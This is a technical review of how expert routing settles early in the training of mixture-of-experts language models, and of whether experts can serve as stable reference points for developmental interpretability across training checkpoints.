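# Early routing lock-in as a reference point for studying how mixture-of-experts models develop

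## Background: experts, routers and training checkpoints

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them to process each piece of input. Most large language models are transformers, which alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in a text, and feed-forward networks, which process each position separately. An MoE language model replaces some or all of the feed-forward networks with sets of parallel experts. A small learned component, the router, picks a few experts for each token (a word or part of one). This reduces computation because the model can have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token.

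The router's choices tend to settle early in training. After this routing lock-in, the router keeps sending most tokens to largely the same experts until training ends. This could help researchers who study how a network's internal mechanisms form. They compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training, and they need to know which part of one checkpoint corresponds to which part of the next. An expert with steady traffic might serve as a reference point that researchers can identify at every checkpoint and use to describe what changed around it or inside it. Whether it can depends on what happens to the expert's contents while its traffic stays steady.

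### Inside an MoE layer

Much of the direct evidence comes from one open model, OLMoE (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024). It has 16 layers, each with 64 experts, eight of which process any given token. About 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters are active per token.

A token reaches the experts of a layer as a vector $x$ of 2,048 numbers, which the earlier parts of the model have computed from the token and the text before it. The router is a single linear layer. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix with one row per expert and so produces 64 scores, $r(x)$. A softmax function converts the scores into routing probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. The layer keeps the eight experts with the highest scores, runs $x$ through each of them, multiplies each output by that expert's routing probability and adds up the results:

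$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $k$ is 8. The model adds this sum to the token's running vector and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and its own 64 experts. A token's route in a layer is the set of eight experts selected there, one of about 4.4 billion possible sets. Its path is the sequence of routes through all 16 layers.

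The router either selects an expert or doesn't, so when a token's eighth and ninth highest scores are nearly tied, a tiny update to the model's parameters can change its route, although the expert it loses had the smallest routing weight of the eight. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that the probabilities can also keep shifting after the set of selected experts has stopped changing. During pretraining, OLMoE's loss includes a penalty for using experts unevenly, because without one some experts can go unused. The router therefore learns partly to spread tokens across experts, and not only to choose the most useful ones.

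Each expert is a small feed-forward network with 1,024 hidden units, or neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write out what one neuron does. In slightly simplified notation, neuron $i$ of an expert has two vectors of input weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and an output vector $w_i$. It computes an activation

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

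where SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones almost unchanged. With $p$ as the expert's routing probability, the neuron then contributes $p \, a_i \, w_i$ to the output of the layer. The whole MoE layer is thus a sum over neurons. An OLMoE layer holds 65,536 of them and uses 8,192 for each token. The router controls $p$ and nothing else in that product, so training can rewrite $g_i$, $u_i$ and $w_i$ for every neuron in an expert without moving a single token to another expert.

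### Neurons, features and superposition

A network need not represent each property of its input with a single neuron, so interpretability researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this word is part of a date". A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has reason to represent many more properties than that. It can do so by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies this arrangement.

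For example, three features can be represented in a plane as arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other. When only the first is present, a readout along its own arrow gives 1 and a readout along either of the others gives −0.5, which a simple threshold can remove. When two are present at once, the readout for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works better when features seldom occur together. Most properties of text are absent from most tokens, so letting the arrows overlap is usually worthwhile.

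As a result, a neuron's output vector will generally point partly along several features, and several neurons, perhaps in different experts, will contribute to one feature. Whole experts are ambiguous in the same way. Muennighoff and colleagues list the tokens that go most consistently to particular experts in layer 7 of the finished OLMoE. Expert 43 receives place names and nationalities, which seem clearly related. Expert 37 receives weekdays, "Christmas", "Olympic" and "rugby", and expert 0 receives fragments of drug names along with "login", "password" and "Essay". Expert 37 may handle one feature, such as scheduled events, and expert 0 the vocabulary of spam, or each may handle several unrelated features. We can't tell which from a list of incoming tokens. Zhou and colleagues looked inside the experts of six released models and found that the neurons most important for a subject such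 as medicine or code tend to be in experts that also serve other subjects.

### Developmental interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers use a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes, usually starting with the finished model. Researchers in developmental interpretability instead repeat a measurement on a series of training checkpoints to learn when a structure appeared, which weights it occupies and what it grew out of.

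The term comes from *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), a research agenda that followed a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory. That theory describes learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. The agenda's central analogy is with developmental biology, which explains an organism through the steps by which it develops from an embryo.

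Hoogland and colleagues proposed organising the work around phase transitions, short periods of training in which a model's internal structure changes abruptly. Researchers had already observed several, and transitions can be detected in quantities that are easy to monitor. They might also recur across networks, as organs recur across mice. A researcher who knows when and where the important changes happened can ignore most of the training run and most of the weights. John Wentworth, commenting on the agenda, added that transitions matter for safety because a model changes slowly enough between them for observers to extrapolate, but extrapolation fails at a transition.

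The agenda's theoretical basis was less secure than its motive. Singular learning theory predicts sudden jumps in a probability distribution over parameter settings as data accumulate, whereas a training run follows one trajectory through those settings. The link between the two was a conjecture. The agenda also listed ways the programme might fail: transitions could account for too little of the structure, happen constantly, involve most of the network each time, or produce pieces that nobody can fit together.

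Timaeus, a research organisation that Hoogland helped to found, took up the programme. Its launch post of October 2023, *Announcing Timaeus*, set the goal of building evaluation tools to prevent dangerous capabilities and values from developing. By February 2024 the group had adopted the biologists' more modest term "developmental stages". It measured these partly with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a model's effective complexity. The 2023 agenda's working hypothesis was that enough structure, though not all of it, forms in transitions. In *Timaeus's First Four Months*, the group wrote that it now expected "enough important structure" to form in discrete stages for the approach to be viable.

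One motivating example came from dense transformers, in which every token passes through all the feed-forward parameters. An induction head is an attention head that looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to be predicted. If "Port Talbot" has appeared once in a document, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Talbot" after the next "Port". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reported that such heads form within a short window early in training, at the same time as models become markedly better at using earlier context. Researchers can look for these heads at any checkpoint by giving the model a random sequence twice in a row and recording which heads, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current one the first time. Because the test identifies heads by their behaviour, researchers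 don't have to assume that an induction head at one checkpoint was already one a thousand steps earlier.

### The matching problem

There is no such ready-made test for experts. Before saying that a mechanism formed, moved or vanished between two checkpoints, a researcher must decide which part of the earlier model to compare with which part of the later one.

Within one training run, an expert can be matched across checkpoints by its index. Training updates weights in place, so expert 27 of layer 7 occupies the same slot at step 5,000 and at step 1,220,000, and the same row of the router produces its score. Muennighoff and colleagues rely on this to measure router saturation, the share of a token's selected experts at an intermediate checkpoint that the final checkpoint also selects. But the index identifies only a location, and gradient descent may have changed all 1,024 neurons there.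 The incoming vector $x$ also changes because the earlier layers are still learning, so even an expert with frozen weights could process the same word differently. A change in routes may reveal that a function has moved from one expert to another, but the routes can stay the same if the function moves between neurons of the same expert.

Between runs, an expert's index loses even this limited meaning. The layer sums its experts' outputs, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping experts 3 and 40, along with their rows in the router, leaves the model's output unchanged for every input. Each OLMoE layer has about $10^{89}$ such equivalent orderings, and the neurons within each expert can be reordered in the same way. In a model trained from random initial weights, chance partly determines which index ends up with which role. Comparing two runs therefore requires matching experts by the tokens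 they receive or the outputs they produce, and each match is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. Features are harder still to match because they have no index even within a run.

An expert, a neuron or a feature has to meet three requirements before it can do the work of a reference point.

1. *It receives the same inputs.* The same tokens must reach it at each checkpoint, or the researcher will mistake a change of traffic for a change of mechanism. Stable routes speak directly to this requirement, though only for tokens: the vectors that stand for those tokens may drift.
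2. *Its contents persist or change traceably.* Some change is inevitable in a model that is still learning, and a developmental study would have nothing to report without it. The researcher needs to be able to follow the change from one checkpoint to the next and say which earlier component became which later one.
3. *An intervention confirms its function.* A component can be active on certain text without mattering to what the model does with it. The usual check is to remove the component, or replace it with its counterpart from another checkpoint, and observe the effect on the output.

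Interventions on experts need some care because deleting one of a token's eight experts leaves seven others contributing, and the result may depend on whether the ninth-ranked expert replaces it. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons rather than whole experts. They chose the neurons most important for a subject and found that the models relied on them. They used released models, so their results do not show whether the same neurons had the same function earlier in training.

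### Which models researchers can use

All of this requires checkpoints from the middle of training. Few developers release them, and more are available for dense models than for mixture-of-experts models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which abilities emerge, used about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models, all of them dense.

There are few MoE models to choose from. Besides OLMoE, there are an older series, *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), and a family of seven small models, *FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025). Two larger releases followed in 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) presents a 16-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker AMD. The newest series, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), includes two MoE models, the larger with 375 billion parameters. Several of these designs add shared experts,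 which process every token regardless of the router's output.

| Model | Source | Experts per MoE layer | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Muennighoff and colleagues | 64, 8 active | 5.1 trillion | every 5,000 steps (about 20 billion tokens) |
| OpenMoE | Xue and colleagues | 32, 2 active | 1.1 trillion | every 200 billion tokens |
| FLAME-MoE (seven sizes) | Kang and colleagues | 64, 8 active, of which 2 shared | 4.4 to 23.1 billion | 10 per model, evenly spaced |
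| Instella-MoE | Liu and colleagues | 64 routed, 6 active, plus 2 shared | 7.1 trillion | 6, one per training stage |
| K2-Horizon 36B | K2 Team | 100 routed, 8 active, plus 1 shared | 21.9 trillion | 69 across all stages |
| K2-Horizon 375B | K2 Team | 192 routed, 8 active, plus 1 shared | 15.1 trillion | 68 across all stages |

The spacing of checkpoints matters more than their number because routing settles so early. OLMoE has more than 240 checkpoints, yet by step 5,000, at 1% of pretraining, the router in some layers already makes about 60% of its final choices. The checkpoints are therefore well suited to studying what happens inside experts after lock-in, but not to showing lock-in itself or deciding whether it is the kind of abrupt stage that researchers in developmental interpretability look for. Xue and colleagues had a worse version of this problem because they kept a checkpoint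 only every 200 billion tokens. Their storage was limited, and they had not expected the router to fix its choices so early.

FLAME-MoE covers part of the gap. Its largest model trained on 23.1 billion tokens, slightly more than OLMoE had seen by step 5,000, and its ten checkpoints are about 2.3 billion tokens apart. The smallest model's checkpoints are less than half a billion tokens apart. However, these are complete short runs, each with its own learning-rate warm-up and decay, and the first tenth of a short run may not resemble the start of a run two hundred times as long.

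The two releases from 2026 are less helpful for studying early pretraining. Instella-MoE provides a single checkpoint from the end of pretraining, which is useful mainly for studying how fine-tuning changes the experts. K2-Horizon has many more checkpoints, but over much longer runs. Even if all 68 checkpoints of the 375-billion-parameter model came from pretraining, they would be more than 220 billion tokens apart on average. The K2 Team also changed that model's data mix after about 7 trillion tokens, so a shift in its experts around that point could reflect the new data. For the 36-billion-parameter model, the team trained a dense counterpart on the same data with the same settings, so researchers can check whether a change in the experts also occurs in a network without experts.

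## How early routing settles and how fixed it is

An expert can serve as a reference point only if the same tokens keep reaching it. Published figures on whether they do range from 95% agreement between checkpoints to a rank correlation of 0.19, but they come from different models and use different measures. Some researchers compare a checkpoint with the end of training, others with the checkpoint just before it. Some track individual tokens, while others only count how many tokens each expert receives.

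### Agreement with the final router

Muennighoff and colleagues compared OLMoE's routes at four intermediate checkpoints with its routes at the end of pretraining, using a sample of held-out web text. Router saturation averages the overlap between the two routes over all tokens in the sample:

$$\text{Saturation}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i} |S_i(t) \cap S_i(T)|}{kN}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $S_i(t)$ is the set of $k$ experts the router selects for token $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ is the final checkpoint. If five of a token's eight experts at step 5,000 are also among its final eight, the token scores 5/8. Each layer has its own average.

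In the layers that settled fastest, saturation was about 60% at step 5,000, after 20 billion tokens, and about 80% at 40% of pretraining, after about two trillion tokens. The team describes step 5,000 as 1% of the way through pretraining, but 20 billion is 0.4% of OLMoE's 5,133 billion tokens.

Some of this agreement would arise by chance. Two random sets of eight experts out of 64 share one expert on average, which gives a saturation of 12.5%. To correct for this, we can ask how much of the possible agreement above chance the router had reached:

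$$\frac{0.60-0.125}{1-0.125}\approx 0.54 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.80-0.125}{1-0.125}\approx 0.77$$

The correction assumes that all experts receive equal numbers of tokens. If some receive more than others, two unrelated routers will overlap more often because both select the heavily used experts more often. This matters little here, since OLMoE spreads generic web text fairly evenly over its experts.

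Even the corrected figures are averages, so a saturation of 60% could mean that 60% of tokens already have all eight of their final experts and the rest have none, or that nearly every token has about five of the eight. Muennighoff and colleagues write that the model at this point "already uses the same 8 experts" as at the end, which fits only the first case, and only for some of the tokens. Saturation also has to reach 100% at the final checkpoint, because that checkpoint is compared with itself, so the evidence for early settling is the height of the curve near the start of training rather than its rise.

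Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the measurement for only the top expert, the one with the highest routing probability, and found that it settled more slowly than the set of eight. Some of the continuing change in OLMoE's routing is therefore in how the router ranks experts within a largely settled set.

Routing settled earlier in later layers, and layer 0 was far slower than the rest. Muennighoff and colleagues connect this with a problem in another model, DeepSeekMoE, whose developers used an ordinary feed-forward network in the first layer because the load on that layer's experts took longer to even out. If the first layer's router keeps changing its choices, one expert can suddenly receive far more tokens than the others.

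The equation of an MoE layer suggests one reason for early settling: only the selected experts contribute to the output, so only they learn from a given token. An expert that happens to receive certain tokens early on will improve at processing them, which tends to reinforce that routing. Another possible reason is that routing depends heavily on which word the token is, and this never changes during training. Xue and colleagues, who reported early settling in OpenMoE before OLMoE existed, found such a dependence. But it can't be the whole explanation, because layer 0 is closest to the raw token and settles last, while the later layers of OLMoE settle first and route more according to the word the model is about to predict.

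### The same pattern in other models

Kang and colleagues measured saturation in their FLAME-MoE models. In the largest, with 10.3 billion parameters, saturation rose sharply within the first few thousand of about 11,000 steps, and most layers had passed 70% by the midpoint. Deeper layers again generally saturated faster. The router's top choice of expert matched its final one more often than its top eight choices did, the reverse of OLMoE's pattern, so there is no general rule about which settles first. Larger models in the family settled more slowly, especially in their early layers. They also trained on more tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it is still a reason for caution about extending these figures to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

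Kang and colleagues also found signs that routing becomes more sharply organised after it has mostly settled. They measured co-activation, the share of one expert's tokens that also go to a particular other expert. In the last layer of the largest model, the highest value for any pair rose from 0.51 at 10% of pretraining to 0.70 at the end. For several experts, they also took the two tokens that went to each most consistently at the end, checked them at earlier checkpoints, and found that their consistency had increased over training. This second result is weaker evidence, because tokens chosen for high consistency at the end will tend to be less consistent at any other time.

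A third set of measurements comes from *On DeepSeekMoE* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a mainly theoretical study of how much data is needed to estimate experts accurately. Its experiments include language models with 158 million and 679 million parameters, trained on 6.5 billion and 26.2 billion tokens respectively. For each size, the team built versions with and without shared experts and with two kinds of gating, the function that turns router scores into weights. With the usual softmax gating, raising one expert's score lowers every other expert's weight. Normalised sigmoid gating first converts each score separately into a number between zero and one, then divides each number by their total.

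After 5% of training, average saturation across all layers was as high as about 60%, depending on the version. Models with sigmoid gating settled faster than those with softmax, and their layers differed less from one another. Layer 0 was again the slowest to settle. How early routing locks in therefore depends partly on the model's design, and OLMoE, which uses softmax, may not be typical of newer models.

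The 5% point in these runs comes after about 0.3 billion tokens for the smaller models and 1.3 billion for the larger ones, far earlier than OLMoE's first public checkpoint. However, the same saturation is weaker evidence that routing has settled when the run is short. Nguyen and colleagues' larger models had about 25 billion training tokens left in which their routing could change, while OLMoE had more than five trillion.

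### Agreement between neighbouring checkpoints

Saturation requires the final checkpoint, so nobody can calculate it while a model is still training. The alternative is to compare each checkpoint with the previous one. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, did so to find out why MoE models suffer more than dense models when developers repeat their training data. They suspected that routes freeze early, leaving each expert to see the same small portion of the data again and again until it memorises it. (They later concluded that what the experts learn matters more than the routes themselves.)

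The paper measures routing stability, the share of tokens whose top expert is the same at two consecutive checkpoints, averaged over layers. It uses a fixed batch of 16,384 tokens of held-out web text. The main example is a small model with 80 million active parameters and 64 experts per layer, four of them active, with checkpoints 200 steps apart.

At step 200, stability was about 2%, close to the 1.6% expected by chance, because the model had started from random weights. It was 60% at step 400, stayed above 90% throughout the second half of training, and ended above 95%. The other models in the study, which had different numbers and sizes of experts, followed a similar course. Repeating the data raised stability somewhat, up to about 16 or 32 repetitions, but more repetitions lowered it.

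It isn't clear how far into training step 400 was. Jha and colleagues put it at 10%, but their listed batch size and the model's budget of 1.6 billion tokens imply a run of only about 1,500 steps, which would put it at about a quarter. Either way, the model had seen fewer than half a billion tokens. Their study is the closest look available at the start of lock-in, but it used a far smaller model and a far shorter run than OLMoE's.

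High agreement between neighbouring checkpoints may mean that the router has settled or that the weights are moving less. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and OLMoE's falls to zero over the last 100 billion tokens. Agreement also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Jha and colleagues kept checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for another set of models, and they warn that stability values from the two sets are not comparable.

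Nguyen and colleagues used a similar measure, the router change rate, which covers the whole set of selected experts:

$$\text{Change rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i} |S_i(t+1) \setminus S_i(t)|}{kN}$$

A second measure is the share of a token's experts at the next checkpoint that the router had not selected at the current one. Sigmoid gating again gave steadier routes. More surprisingly, layer 0 was only slightly less steady than the other layers, although it took much longer to reach its final routes. This is probably because changes in layer 0 accumulate, moving the router a little further from where it began at each checkpoint. In the other layers, more of the changes may be tokens switching between two experts and back. Distinguishing these cases requires both measures.

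### How small changes add up

Suppose that 95% of tokens keep their top expert from one checkpoint to the next. If each interval affects a fresh random 5% of tokens, regardless of which ones changed before, then the share that has never changed after ten intervals is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A router that reassigns only 5% of tokens in each interval looks almost frozen, but it could reassign 40% of them over ten intervals. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that changes in one interval are independent of changes in the others. If the same 5% of tokens switched back and forth every time, the other 95% would keep their original assignments however many intervals passed. If each interval instead affected only tokens that had never changed before, 50% would keep theirs after ten intervals.

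OLMoE's figures suggest that its routing changes were not independent, or were much rarer than 5% per 200 steps. OLMoE took more than 700,000 steps between the 40% mark and the end of pretraining, or about 3,700 intervals of 200. If 5% of selections had changed independently in each interval, agreement would have fallen almost to chance within the first hundred intervals. But up to 80% of the selected experts were the same at the 40% mark and at the end. This saturation result is good evidence of long-term stability, which high agreement between neighbouring checkpoints could not have provided.

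Changes also add up across layers. A token passes through 16 routers in OLMoE, and its path is unchanged only if every one of them makes the same choice as before. Suppose that in each layer 80% of tokens keep their top expert, and that whether a token changes in one layer is independent of whether it changes in another. The share of tokens that keep the same top expert in all 16 layers is then

$$0.80^{16} \approx 0.03$$

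Routing changes in different layers are unlikely to be fully independent. Each router's input depends partly on the earlier experts, so a change in one layer may cause changes in later ones. Ambiguous tokens may also be easy to reassign in every layer. If changes cluster on the same tokens, more paths will stay unchanged than if the layers were independent, though never more than 80%.

The calculation also overstates the stability of routes in one respect, because it follows only the top expert, while OLMoE sends each token to eight experts in each layer. If each of the eight had an independent 80% chance of remaining in the set, only about 17% of tokens would keep the full set in even one layer. Many of the lost experts would be the lowest-ranked ones, which contribute least to the output. But if a path is defined by exact sets of experts, almost every path would probably change during pretraining,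 even in a model whose saturation looks high.

### Stable loads with changing tokens

Some evidence about routing concerns only how busy each expert is. Zhou and colleagues define the load shift between two checkpoints $a$ and $b$ as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{e}\left|\frac{C_e^{a}}{\sum_{e'} C_{e'}^{a}}-\frac{C_e^{b}}{\sum_{e'} C_{e'}^{b}}\right|$$

where $C_e^a$ is the number of tokens that expert $e$ receives at checkpoint $a$. This is the smallest fraction of token assignments that would have to move between experts to turn one distribution of load into the other.

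The actual number of moves may be far larger. In layer 7 of OLMoE, expert 37 receives weekdays and expert 43 receives place names. If each received 1,000 tokens from some sample of text, and the two had exchanged roles by the next checkpoint, each would still receive 1,000 tokens. The load shift would be zero, although all 2,000 assignments had changed. A large load shift proves that routes have changed, but routes can also change with little or no load shift.

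Zhou and colleagues treat routing as nearly stable when the load shift is at most 5%, and they use this threshold in their main evidence that neurons reorganise under stable routing. However, experts could exchange tokens and still meet this threshold. Muennighoff and colleagues' evidence about fine-tuning has the same weakness. They stopped penalising uneven expert use when they fine-tuned OLMoE, yet the penalty they would have applied on the fine-tuning data barely changed, from 12.22 to 12.16. They attribute this to routing being fixed early in pretraining. That may be right, but the result shows only that the experts remained about equally busy.

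Expert loads change a good deal over nearly the whole of pretraining. Zhou and colleagues ranked the experts in each layer by how many tokens they received from each of eleven sets of text, on subjects such as code, medicine and law. They correlated the rankings at an early checkpoint with those at a late one. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.543 for OLMoE, between 20 billion and 5.033 trillion tokens of training, and 0.190 for OpenMoE, between 200 billion and 1.1 trillion.

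The OLMoE comparison starts at the checkpoint where Muennighoff and colleagues found a saturation of up to 60%. The two results are compatible, because if at least 40% of assignments change between that checkpoint and the end, heavily used experts can easily lose tokens on a particular subject while lightly used ones gain them. Rank correlation is also sensitive when loads are similar, because moving a few tokens can then change the order of many experts. The penalty for uneven use keeps overall loads similar, although loads for a single subject can differ widely.

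OpenMoE's 0.190 is the lowest figure of all and is harder to interpret. OpenMoE was also the first model in which researchers reported that routing settles early. One possible reason for the low figure is that OpenMoE limits how many tokens an expert can accept at once. Zhou and colleagues counted only the accepted tokens, so several busy experts could have counts near the same limit, which would make their order partly arbitrary. But the result may also reflect real changes in the experts' order. Two other measures also suggest that the order was far from fixed over the same interval, with correlations of 0.526 for the summed importance of each expert's neurons and 0.485 for the size of its weighted output.

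In OLMoE, the corresponding figures were 0.433 and 0.458, both lower than the figure for load. The first is an example of small changes adding up. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE through 34 pretraining checkpoints, about 150 billion tokens apart on average. The median correlation in summed importance was 0.99 between neighbouring checkpoints, but the average correlation between the first and last checkpoints was 0.433.

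Correlations were much higher over a shorter, later stretch of training. In the second training stage of a newer version of OLMoE, the rankings of experts by load had a correlation of 0.991 between 21 billion and 101 billion tokens into that stage. This interval is about one-sixtieth as long as the pretraining comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the later stage and how much to the shorter interval. Late stability also doesn't guarantee that routing won't change when the model is trained on new data. When AMD fine-tuned Instella-MoE on instructions, the correlation between the loads before and after was 0.788.

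### How much is fixed, and by when

| Source | Model | Measure | Interval | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 80M active parameters | same top expert | steps 200 to 400 | 60% | 1.6% |
| Jha and colleagues | 80M active parameters | same top expert | last 200-step intervals | above 95% | 1.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 158M and 679M parameters | saturation | 5% of training to the end | up to about 60% | 9–12% |
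| Kang and colleagues | largest FLAME-MoE | saturation | midpoint to the end | over 70% in most layers | depends on $k$ |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | OLMoE | saturation | 20 billion tokens to the end | up to about 60% | 12.5% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | OLMoE | saturation | 40% of pretraining to the end | up to about 80% | 12.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | OLMoE | correlation of expert loads | 20 to 5,033 billion tokens | 0.543 | 0 |
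| Zhou and colleagues | OpenMoE | correlation of expert loads | 200 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens | 0.190 | 0 |

There is strong evidence that most of a token's experts in the later layers settle early. Three teams found this with the same measure in separately trained models, at levels far above chance. The evidence is weaker for the first layer, for the exact set of experts, and for an expert's share of the text on a particular subject. The layer-by-layer figures give little reason to expect a token's complete path through the layers to be stable.

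Saturation also shows how much the set of tokens routed to a single expert changes during training. In OLMoE's best layers, saturation is 60% at step 5,000, so by the end of pretraining an average expert will have lost about 40% of the tokens it received at that step and gained about as many others. Starting 40% of the way through pretraining reduces this turnover to about 20%, but it skips the first two trillion tokens, when many of the mechanisms of interest may have formed.

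Researchers can instead start early but compare the expert only on tokens it receives at both checkpoints. They can identify those tokens because OLMoE's weights and data are public. They should use the kind of text they care about, because an average over web text gives most weight to common words. A rare word could change experts several times without visibly affecting that average.

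## The case for experts as fixed reference points

If an expert receives much the same mix of tokens from early in pretraining until the end, researchers know at every checkpoint both where it is and what it has to process. They don't know both for any part of a dense feed-forward layer. For this argument to hold, routing only has to be stable enough that changes inside an expert come mostly from learning and not from a change in the tokens it receives.

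### Constant token streams

In each training step, the gradient for the weights $\theta_e$ of expert $e$ is a sum over the tokens that the router sends to it:

$$\nabla_{\theta_e} L = \sum_{t \,:\, e \in S(t)} p_e(x_t)\, J_e(x_t)^{\top} \delta_t$$

Here $S(t)$ is the route of token $t$ in this layer, and $p_e$ is the routing probability. $J_e$ describes how the expert's output changes with its weights, and $\delta_t$ describes how the loss changes with the layer's output. Once routes have settled, the mix of token kinds entering the sum stays constant from step to step, even though the text is mostly new each time. Jha and colleagues describe each expert as updating on a "near-stationary" subset of the tokens.

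The strongest version of the argument is that lock-in splits the training of an OLMoE layer into 64 smaller learning problems. Each expert has about 6.3 million weights and receives an eighth of the tokens on average, or about 640 billion over the whole of pretraining. A researcher can use an expert's index to find it in every checkpoint, run it on the kind of text it has always received, and track how its output changes. If one neuron's role passes to another, the researcher has to search only 1,023 candidates for the successor instead of 65,535 across the layer, provided that the role stays inside the expert.

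Neurons in a dense layer have indices too, but every neuron receives every token. A researcher could divide the layer into groups of neurons that tend to be active together, but would have to find those groups again at each checkpoint and show that they match the earlier ones.

The 64 problems aren't independent. The vector $x_t$ depends on earlier layers, and $\delta_t$ depends on later layers and on the seven other experts that process the same token. An expert may therefore have to change because other layers or experts changed. But a researcher with the checkpoints can record both quantities and so at least measure how much an expert's problem has shifted.

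Developers can also deliberately keep each expert's stream of tokens constant. *StableMoE* (2022) presents a two-stage training method in which a frozen routing function assigns tokens to experts throughout the second stage. The rest of the model, including the experts and the weight the layer gives each expert's output, keeps learning without changing these assignments. Developers can drop the penalty for uneven expert use at this stage because it can no longer affect the routing.

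Theory also offers some support for the idea that an expert's contents persist. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) analyses a simple classification problem in which the data fall into clusters. Each input carries one signal that identifies its cluster and another that determines its label. The experts pick up the label signals early and provably retain them while the router learns to recognise the clusters. However, the experts settle before the router here, whereas the argument assumes the reverse, and a language model has far more to learn after its routes settle.

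Steady traffic also doesn't guarantee that an expert develops a function of its own. As Jha and colleagues point out, experts that receive entirely different tokens may still learn similar functions. They removed one expert's output at a time from their trained models and measured how much the loss increased. Repeating the training data 32 times, instead of using it once, multiplied this increase by 1.1 in models with 16 experts per layer and by 2.3 in models with 128. Dropout, which randomly blanks out activations during training, consistently made the increase smaller, but they concluded that it did not affect how firmly the routes settled. So two models can have similarly steady routes and still differ in how much they depend on any one expert.

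### Early settling in OLMoE and a dense model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence from training checkpoints in *Deconstructing Pre-training*. They compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory, to test whether the neurons that help a model recall facts stay important as training continues.

Their importance score, Gated-LPI (for log-probability increase), measures how much a neuron's output raises the probability of the correct next token $y$. In the notation used earlier for an expert's neuron,

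$$I_i = \log P(y \mid x + p\,a_i w_i) - \log P(y \mid x)$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ computed directly from the token's running vector at that layer, as if no later layers followed. If the neuron's contribution raises this probability from 0.10 to 0.12, its score is $\log 1.2$, or about 0.18. The routing probability $p$ makes the score "gated", so that a neuron in a barely selected expert gets little credit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, had already used this weighting on finished models. Because the score skips the later layers, it can miss a neuron that helps only by preparing information for them.

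The test data consist of 906 subject–object pairs from 12 relations. Some relations are factual, such as a country's capital or language. Others concern words (antonyms, first and last letters), common sense (the colour of the inside of a fruit) or social associations (the gender people associate with an occupation). The model completes a prompt such as "The capital of France is the city of". HIT@10 is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is among the model's ten highest-ranked tokens.

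| Measure | Training steps | OLMoE | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top 1% of feed-forward neurons, consecutive checkpoints | 10,000–70,000 | 22.2% | 6.3% |
| Same | 100,000–600,000 | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| Share of importance gains going to the top 1% of gainers | average over checkpoints | 48.9% | 26.4% |
| Correlation of layer profiles | 10,000–600,000 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Relative variation of a layer's importance | 10,000–600,000 | 0.37 | 5.01 |
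| Fall in HIT@10 after masking the top 1% of feed-forward neurons | average over checkpoints | 35.5% | 96.2% |
| Fall in HIT@10 after masking the top ten attention heads | average over checkpoints | 9.4% | 50.4% |

To measure overlap, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the largest absolute scores at each checkpoint. They divided the number of neurons that two consecutive top sets share by the number that appear in either. In OLMoE this overlap reached 27% at 70,000 steps, fell to 17.1% at 200,000 and rose to 44.2% by 1.2 million. An overlap of 17.1% means that about 29% of one top set is also in the next, and 44.2% means about 61%. In OLMo-7B the overlap peaked at 10.2% and declined to 4.9%. Two random sets would overlap by about 0.5%, so both models keep some of their important neurons, and OLMoE keeps far more.

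The team interprets the dip in overlap at 200,000 steps as a phase in which the model refines its choice of neurons. But the previous checkpoint was 100,000 steps earlier, a longer gap than those at the start of training, and a longer gap would lower the overlap even if nothing unusual happened.

The measure of importance gains takes the increase in the size of each neuron's score since the previous checkpoint, counting decreases as zero, and calculates the share of the total increase that went to the 1% of neurons that gained most. Wang and colleagues take OLMoE's 48.9% to mean that nearly half of all gains keep reinforcing the same core. The result doesn't establish this, because the measure selects the largest gainers afresh at every checkpoint, and they could be different neurons each time.

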